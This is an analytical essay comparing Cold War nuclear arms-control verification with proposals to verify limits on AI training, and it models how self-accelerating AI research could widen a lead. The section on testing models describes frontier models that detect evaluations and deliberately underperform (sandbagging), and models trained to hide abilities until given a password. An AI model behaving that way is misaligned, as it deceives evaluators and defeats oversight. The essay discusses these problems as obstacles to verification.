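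Both governments knew about the loophole before they signed. In 1970 the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of multiple warheads if inspectors could verify compliance. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let its engineers catch up with the Americans, who had already run tests. Neither side accepted the other's offer.

The United States and the Soviet Union partly solved the problem of verifying warhead limits in the 1979 SALT II treaty, which the United States never ratified but both sides largely observed for several years. Neither side could see the warheads inside the other's missiles, but each could observe the other's flight tests. So if a country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying them.

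### What there is to count in AI

A limit on AI training would also have to use a stand-in, because nobody can count capability itself.

| Item | Can inspectors count it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Mostly | Large ones need a lot of power and cooling |
| Advanced chips | Yes, if counting starts at the factory | Few companies make them, and each chip can have an identity number |
| Operations in a training run | Only with the developer's cooperation | The figures are in the developer's own records |
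| Algorithms | No | People can carry them in their heads |
| Copies of a trained model | No | Anyone who has the file can copy it |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Most proposals therefore count chips, or use chips to count the operations performed in training. But the number of operations doesn't measure how capable the resulting model is. A training run of a given size can produce a more capable model every year, much as the same silo could later hold a missile with more warheads.

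Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If two governments capped training runs at 10^26 operations, which takes about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months, and the sixfold rate continued, then after a year a developer could stay under the cap and still reach a capability that would have taken about 6 × 10^26 operations when the cap was set.

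| Years after the cap | Starting-year operations that a run at the cap is now worth | H100s needed for three months to match the first year's largest legal run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | about 4,200 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | about 700 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | about 120 |

After one year, the cap permits a model that would have needed 6 × 10^26 operations when the treaty began. After three years, a developer could match the first year's best model using a cluster that fits in a large room.

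The sixfold figure is uncertain because it depends on reducing capability to a single number, which Ho and colleagues concede is a simplification. An older estimate, from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), is much lower. They found that the computing needed to match one image-recognition system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. At that rate, matching the first year's largest legal run would still take about 5,300 chips three years later. The cap weakens either way, but at the slower rate inspectors have much longer to adjust it.

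A fixed cap would still slow the frontier. If developers would otherwise have quadrupled the size of their runs every year, the cap would cut annual growth in run size and efficiency combined from 24-fold to sixfold. Negotiators could lower the cap each year to offset the gains in efficiency. But a lower cap covers smaller clusters, so within two or three years inspectors would be checking universities and ordinary businesses as well as a handful of giant data centres.

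The method used to verify missile limits in the 1979 SALT II treaty would be hard to copy for AI. It worked because neither side could rely on a missile with multiple warheads without testing it in view of the other, and because a missile can lift only so much weight. A developer can test a better algorithm privately, and nobody knows how far efficiency can improve. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer, without any new training run.

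The threshold may also be too high already. After Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, the LessWrong user backslashN called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some of these plans would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN suspects that smaller, unmonitored clusters are already large enough, or nearly so. Kaplan's figure does not prove this, but it suggests that a cap of 10^26 operations would miss much of the frontier.

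### Why chips are not uranium

According to Baker, nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because producing them at weapons grade is the hardest step in building a bomb, and because both are rare and radioactive. The first reason also applies well to advanced chips. Fewer companies can make these chips than there are countries that can enrich uranium, so inspectors could start by counting chips at a few factories.

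Chips don't give off radiation, though. An IAEA inspector can wipe a cloth over a wall and send it to a laboratory, which may find particles of uranium years after the equipment is gone. A room that once held 10,000 chips keeps no such trace. Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount needed for one bomb. Its critics think a bomb could need as little as an eighth of that. Better design can therefore weaken a nuclear limit too, but only slightly, because physics sets a minimum amount of material. In the example above, the number of chips that matters falls by more than a factor of eight in two years.

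A country can also use chips located in another country over the internet, which it cannot do with centrifuges for enriching uranium. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

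In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused them of misleading the suppliers, Dell and Supermicro, about where the servers were going. Chip smuggling would complicate the first step of any agreement, in which each side declares what it has. To give an honest figure, China would have to list chips that reached it in breach of American law, and Washington could use the list to find the smugglers. Moscow did not have this problem when it declared its missiles in 1987, because the missiles were its own.

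Nuclear verification remained useful despite cheating. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and outsiders learned how close it had come to a bomb only after it lost the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then gave the IAEA wider powers to search for hidden sites, and Baker knows of no major failure where the strengthened rules have applied, though few countries have tested them. A similar delay in fixing a chip-counting system could matter more, because a hidden cluster might finish its work in months.

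### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to check than a cap, because a single missile is a violation. The two governments exchanged lists of where their missiles were, inspected those places and watched each other destroy the missiles. Inspectors mostly looked, counted and measured, often with a tape measure.

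Up to 30 American monitors also lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet monitors lived beside one in Utah. The monitors stayed outside the buildings, but every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through a gate they watched. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American monitors stayed for two decades and X-rayed containers big enough to hold a banned missile. The banned SS-20 looked much like the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

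None of these checks would work at the entrance to a data centre. A trained model has no size or weight that inspectors could measure, and someone could send it out through the same cable that carries answers to customers. Inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing, which could expose a company's most valuable methods or a military's secrets.

Cryptography may make it possible to verify limits on AI without exposing secrets. An essay in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, while keeping the data hidden. China could then confirm that an American training run had stayed below the limit without learning anything about how the run worked. Inspectors under New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, used a cruder method, counting warheads through a soft cover that hid their shape.

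Harack and colleagues propose a simple monitoring device for each data centre and a shared data centre, whose hardware and software both sides have checked, that would analyse confidential records and release only the answer. To avoid making verification look easier than it is, they assume that developers can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that armies and spies will use the same chips. Even so, they think governments could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious work.

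| Type of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The forecast for data centres depends on devices that no rival government has yet tried to defeat. The last line of the table shows the opposite of the Cold War pattern, in which weapons were the easiest things to count.

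Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose checking how companies divide their computing instead of capping individual training runs. Companies would log every job and the chip-hours it used, and publish the share that went to making models more capable. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent, and serving customers takes 51 per cent. They don't consider basic logs robust against a company determined to cheat, but think further audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

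An estimate with a 6 per cent error would be accurate enough to show whether a company had slowed down overall, but not to catch one hidden training run. For a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10^26 operations in under six weeks. Governments would need one system to check for an overall slowdown and another to detect hidden runs.

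### Testing the model itself

A compute cap allows more capable models as algorithms improve, so an alternative is to limit what a model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks of using loss. One is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models kept improving.

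Inspectors could test finished models instead. Baker gives the example of a rule requiring training to stop once a model reaches a certain score on a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Such a rule relies on the test showing the model's full ability, but frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. They could then deliberately score below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the unsolved problems of evaluation.

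An AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, a problem with no Cold War equivalent. Governments hid missiles and encrypted the signals from their test flights, but a missile flew the same way whether or not anyone was watching. The closest precedent is probably Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until it ended. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a government whose model learned such behaviour unintentionally could break a limit without knowing it and still pass every inspection.

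A developer could also cheat by training a model to hide an ability until it receives a password. Counting chips avoids both problems, because a model can't change how many chips its developer bought. Chip counts will therefore probably remain the main check, even though they measure capability poorly.

### Is the problem manageable?

Baker, who did his research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, thinks the problem could become manageable. He considers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and he compares each likely objection with one that nuclear negotiators overcame. Companies will worry about secrets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Inspections will cost money, but by his rough calculation no more than nuclear inspections, for which the IAEA's budget was about $150 million in 2022. Legislators will object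 to new powers for inspectors, but the IAEA started with small research reactors and gained wider powers over decades, and the two superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

His optimism depends on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a limited system that they can expand later. The strength of his argument is that it compares AI verification with what Cold War rivals accepted, whereas critics often compare it with perfect verification. But he wrote in 2023, and the argument covers less of AI development if dangerous models stop needing thousands of chips.

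Daley doubts that better technology will solve the problem of verifying limits on AI, because more monitoring also reveals more secrets. A series of innocuous reports could show how often a laboratory experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, and AI will make such inferences easier to draw. The inspected side therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter inspections. He recommends designing each check so that the inspected side can see exactly what information it reveals, and having both sides test the equipment before their positions harden. He also warns that detecting a violation after the model exists is too late, because its owner may already have copied it. Inspectors could watch a missile burn, but they can't confirm that someone has deleted every copy of a model. They could still watch for the large numbers of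 chips needed to run it widely.

Some sceptics think limits on AI could not be verified. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2025) counts "verification impossibility" among the ways in which AI differs from weapons that governments have managed to limit. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. Their article discloses that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument. The argument is strong against rules on how people use a model, but much weaker against limits on chips. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild", which would require tracking chips very closely. If the United States could do that tracking against China's wishes, it could do it more easily with China's help.

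Panda and McKeon think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and expect the same for AI. The end of New START supports their view, since the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor even though its inspection methods had worked. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear buildup.

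Panda and McKeon advise governments not to plan only for the worst case, and to settle definitions and procedures early. They want technical work to begin now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. There would be few Chinese specialists to invite. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as tiny and says almost nobody in mainland China is working on AI verification for treaties.

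## What happens to a lead if AI speeds up its own development?

In the Cold War weapons races, the side that fell behind usually caught up within about five years.

| Step | First | Second | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen device | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 months |
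| Flight of an intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Test of a missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, August 1968 | Soviet Union, 1973 | about 5 years |

Some of these leads were smaller in practice than the table suggests. No aircraft could carry the American hydrogen device of 1952, and the Soviet Union dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft six months before the United States did.

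A bomb does not help anyone design the next bomb. Weapons laboratories learned much from each test, but a follower could learn most of the same things from its own tests or from spies. Extra warheads also soon brought little added benefit, so the Soviet Union was not left exposed when it got missiles with multiple warheads five years after the United States.

An AI model can work on its own successor. Self-accelerating development is AI progress that speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If this happens, a lead of a few months might widen into a decisive strategic advantage.

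### A model of a lead

Researchers often describe this feedback with one equation. Let A be the capability of the leader's AI on some scale, and let it grow at the rate

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

where k sets the overall speed. The number e, which has nothing to do with the enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*, measures how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. If e is 0, A doubles at regular intervals. If e is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if e is positive, each takes less time.

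If a follower travels the same path T months later, the leader is ahead by the factor by which its own capability has grown in the last T months. When e is 0, that factor never changes. Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A six-month lead is then 6/3.6, or 1.67, doublings, which equals a constant factor of 2^1.67, or about 3.2.

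For any other e, the leader is ahead by a factor of (1 + T/(t* − t))^(1/e), where t is the present date and t* is the date at which the equation makes A infinite. If e is positive, t* lies in the future and the factor grows without limit as that date approaches. If e is negative, t* lies in the past and the factor shrinks towards 1. The table shows what happens to a six-month lead in three cases, in all of which A initially doubles every 3.6 months.

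| Months from now | e = −0.2 | e = 0 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 24 | 1.9 | 3.2 | about 1,100 |

The starting values differ because each value of e implies different growth over the previous six months. With e at 0.2, the leader's AI would be doubling every eight days by month 24 and would become infinite two months later. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, since some limit would take effect first.

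The absolute gap between leader and follower can grow even as the ratio between them shrinks. With e at −0.2, the follower goes from 27 to 53 per cent of the leader's capability in two years, but the absolute gap grows about 17-fold. Whether the ratio or the absolute gap matters depends on what A measures.

The sign of e also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord's example is chess programs, which people rank with Elo ratings. An Elo rating is the logarithm of the strength that determines a player's odds of winning, so a program that gains a fixed number of rating points each month doubles its odds against a fixed opponent at regular intervals. Its progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. A claim that AI progress is accelerating therefore means little without a stated scale.

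### Is e above zero?

In a version of the equation that Ord takes from the economics of research, A is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research labour a given stock of chips supplies. Doubling A doubles the labour, but because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling the labour multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. People also find the easy ideas first, and β measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. Together these effects give e = λ − β, so AI research speeds itself up only if the gain from extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

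Scarce chips and slow experiments lower λ, because researchers have to test their ideas and tests need compute. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. Ten times the labour then yields only about three times the progress (roughly the square root of ten). In this model λ is one half, so e is positive only if β is below one half.

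The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. He points to evidence that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling as it did in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks, since a process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step. Finally, he notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in fields such as chess.

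Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger than his examples from chess and chips. The chess example is weak because, as Ord points out, linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The chip figure supports his opponents as much as it supports him. Chip density rose more than a million-fold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling of density needed only about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. If better chips had supplied the researchers, each doubling would have provided twice as many, and e would have been well above zero. But chipmaking also needed factories and equipment, which extra researchers could not replace, and nobody knows whether good ideas in AI software run out as slowly as they did in chipmaking.

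Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could improve AI software, chip technology or chip production, and that each of these loops could drive accelerating progress by itself. A bottleneck in one loop may therefore not stop the acceleration. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because software can improve inside a single company. An explosion that also ran through chip production would need factories and suppliers in many countries and would spread the gains more widely. It would also start more slowly, giving followers more time to respond.

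Ord thinks reaching infinity is harder than the equation implies, because the improvements come in steps. Each AI system helps to build its successor, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades. If the generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of steps can happen before any given date, so A can't become infinite by then, however large each step is.

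Ord finds it more plausible that growth speeds up while generation times fall, settles into a fast but steady exponential when they can fall no further, and finally flattens near some ceiling. The lead over a follower a fixed time behind would be constant at first, then widen, then hold at a much higher level, and close only at the end. If research ended up running ten times as fast as it does now, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace. At today's doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader would be ahead by a factor of about 100,000 instead of 3.2.

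Ord's result is therefore little comfort to a follower. In his example, an AI's capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, capability would stay finite at every date, but a rival six months behind would trail by a factor of about 6 after half a year and about 54 after a full year.

### METR's measurements and their limits

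Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves later. Measurements can still make one seem more or less likely. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, most of them software work with answers that a program can check.

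The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift every model in the same direction, so it would make a model's abilities uncertain without hiding who was ahead.

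In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. This does affect comparisons, because raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A lead of 3.2 times could have been a small advantage at one point on this scale and a large one at another.

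Ord considers time horizons a poor choice for A in any case. He compares them to the average time a machine runs between failures. A system that never made a mistake on this kind of task would have an infinite horizon but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

Those missing abilities matter for research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of METR tasks that are harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

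Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so a constant gap of this size would not be evidence against rapid growth. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

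### What is happening inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. The technology site Engadget put "leads" in quotation marks in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

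Even if Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still do the other 74 per cent at their old pace. Larger gains require AI to speed up the work that people still lead.

There is evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR concluded from its assessment of Anthropic that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it saw no clear bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns.

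Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much labour would have to increase to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to better methods, so the gain in labour has to be roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up faster, which raises her estimate of the gain needed today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. People often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, but the two figures were reached in different ways.

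Cotra's last step also shows why a doubled pace does not establish that e is positive. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. The speed-up could also be a one-off rise in k, since a new method can raise the pace once without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration of about 90 per cent in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

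The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the project's model gave under a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A model that missed by this much could be wrong again in either direction, but several simpler extrapolations in the same post also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

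### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, much depends on how well AI systems choose which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting data for pretraining. Each model or expert planned experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for all of them so that programming skill would not affect the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

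Measured by the compute needed to reach a given score, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average AI attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt. AI efficiency on this measure has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

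Choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as running them on hardware twice as fast. If the recent trend held, a developer with a six-month lead would get four times as much out of each hour of experimental computing as its follower. The gap between two countries would then be larger than chip controls alone would create, because the one with better models would also be using its chips better.

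In the same attempts, recent models reach good results much sooner than their predecessors did, but final scores are not improving any faster. Regardless of how much compute the models used, those scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. By that measure, a six-month lead is worth a factor of only 1.3.

The problems were also easier than frontier research in important ways, because each participant could check its progress with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, two models became roughly half as efficient, though four problems were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component. The human submissions didn't either, so a few days' work on problems like these may be a poor test of invention.

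Choosing the problem is a separate skill, which *TasteVal* does not test. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the work of human researchers in the same fields. The AI proposals matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches, and using up to 17 times as many AI proposals did not close the gap. In an Anthropic test, the best model agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals was better 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

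Jaffe and Sherburn fed their result into the AI Futures Project's model. The model's estimate of the chance that better choice of experiments alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that a trend from small problems with clear scores also holds for frontier research. The results from Anthropic and *IdeaTaste* give good reason to doubt that assumption for now.

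### Chips, theft and imitation

The growth model assumes that the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, but a follower with fewer chips can't do this. Suppose e is 0, λ is one half, and the follower has a seventh of the leader's compute, about the ratio of China's compute to that of the United States in one estimate from early 2026. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every 3.6 months, the follower's would double every 9.5 months, and the gap would widen even without self-acceleration.

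Theft would close that gap only briefly. If the follower stole the leader's best model and both continued from there, the leader would be ahead again by a factor of 2 after six months and 4.2 after a year. To keep up, the follower would have to keep stealing. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

Imitation works more steadily, and it shortens the delay that the growth model treats as fixed. A leader that sells access to its best AI model also helps its rivals, who can use the model to speed up their own research. In that case, only the models that the leader keeps to itself make its lead grow.

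A leader that wanted to keep its advantage would therefore have a reason to stop selling its best models. Stopping sales would reduce the revenue that pays for its next training run and leave rival governments with less evidence of how far ahead it was. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows. A sharp fall in those times would be an early sign that a lead was about to widen.

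## Is there time for the kind of learning that produced arms control?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limit on long-range missiles in May 1972, nearly 27 years after the first atomic test. They had come close to nuclear war at least once by then, and most of the agreements that made their rivalry safer followed that scare. Governments may not have 27 years to learn about AI. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, and the pace could quicken if AI speeds up its own development.

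### From the Cuban crisis to the missile limits

| Agreement | Signed | Years after first test | What the superpowers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | June 1963 | 18 | Nothing |
| Partial test ban | August 1963 | 18 | Nuclear tests everywhere except underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | 23 | Helping other countries get the bomb |
| Incidents at Sea | May 1972 | 27 | Harassing each other's ships and aircraft |
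| Missile limits | May 1972 | 27 | More launchers and most missile defences |

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and for almost two weeks the two governments prepared for war while their messages travelled slowly. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a letter that hinted at a deal, and its full text took about twelve hours to reach Washington. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador there, later recalled handing coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed two days later to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on Moscow radio to save time.

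Eight months after the crisis, the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter link by cable with a backup radio circuit. The partial test ban followed in August 1963. After almost five years of failed talks, negotiators finished it in ten days once they had set underground tests aside.

The Cuban crisis gave both governments a reason to act on ideas they already had. Test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and people had been suggesting a direct line between the capitals for several years. The later agreements needed other changes. Moscow accepted the non-proliferation treaty only after Washington dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that would have included West Germany. President Johnson proposed talks on missile defences in January 1967, but they did not begin until November 1969, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, just as the two governments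 were about to announce them.

### Learning better means and learning new goals

In *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987), the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguishes two kinds of learning. In simple learning, a government uses new information to choose better means to its existing goals. In complex learning, its leaders recognise conflicts among their goals and change their priorities. The hotline mostly required simple learning. Both governments already wanted to avoid an accidental war, and they learned from the Cuban missile crisis that their communications were too slow.

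The limits on missile defence look more like complex learning. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defences would only make both sides build more missiles to get through them. Kosygin answered angrily that defending one's country was moral and that the offensive weapons were the problem. Five years later his government signed a treaty that banned most such defences. Soviet leaders may have accepted that they were safer if the United States remained sure it could retaliate. Or they may just have wanted to stop a more advanced American programme, which would be simple learning. The treaty text is the same either way, so outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a rival has changed its goals.

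Nye found that learning was uneven. The two countries came to agree less about what forces each side needed than about how destructive the weapons were, how easily governments could lose control of them and why they should not spread. The agreements followed the same pattern: those that required little sacrifice came first, and limits on the main weapons came last.

An agreement to warn a rival about AI accidents would need only simple learning. A limit on frontier training runs would need leaders to decide that a bigger lead could make their own country less safe, which is much further from what they now believe.

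### How much was luck?

Several things went wrong on 27 October 1962 alone. Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and both sides sent up fighters. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, its exhausted captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though the survivors disagreed about the details. Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they could have used against an American invasion.

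Historians can describe Cuba as a lesson only because the crisis ended without a war. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, later attributed that outcome to "plain dumb luck". Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Nobody can check that estimate, but if it was right, waiting for a comparably dangerous "AI Cuba" to bring governments to their senses would mean accepting at least a one-in-three chance of the catastrophe that the resulting treaty was supposed to prevent.

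Avoiding nuclear war still required luck, even after this learning. In September 1983, years after the hotline and the missile limits were in place, Soviet warning satellites showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false.

### Eight doublings in one negotiation

The talks that produced the missile limits lasted about 30 months. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 320-fold in another 30 months, from the 27 hours that public models had reached by November 2026 to about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time human work. METR's earlier estimate, based on models released up to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months. The table shows both rates.

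| Cold War interval | Months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the Incidents at Sea talks to signature | 7 | 4 times | 2 times |
| Cuban crisis to hotline agreement | 8 | 5 times | 2 times |
| Start of the missile talks to signature | 30 | 320 times | 20 times |
| Johnson's proposal to signature of the missile limits | 64 | 225,000 times | 565 times |

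The figures assume that the trend continues for the whole negotiation, but it can't continue forever. If it ran for 17 years, the time between the first atomic test and the Cuban crisis, AI would be completing tasks that take a person longer than the age of the universe. The figures also assume that talks on AI would take as long as talks on missiles, but they could be quicker or fail altogether.

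Time horizons measure only some abilities, and do so unevenly, so a factor of 320 does not mean that AI would become 320 times as dangerous. The figure also doesn't show which country would be ahead, since both countries' models would improve during the talks. A careful negotiator might still keep up at the seven-month rate, but even that rate's factor of 20 is far more than missile negotiators faced. The Soviet force of intercontinental missiles grew by perhaps half between 1969 and 1972.

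Missile technology still advanced faster than the talks. The United States began deploying multiple-warhead missiles in June 1970, seven months after negotiations opened. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement stayed useful much longer than the launcher limits. They governed how the two sides behaved towards each other, so more accurate missiles did not make them obsolete. An AI agreement about warnings and conduct would have a similar advantage over one tied to a specific level of capability. The hotline and Incidents at Sea agreements each took well under a year to negotiate.

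### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

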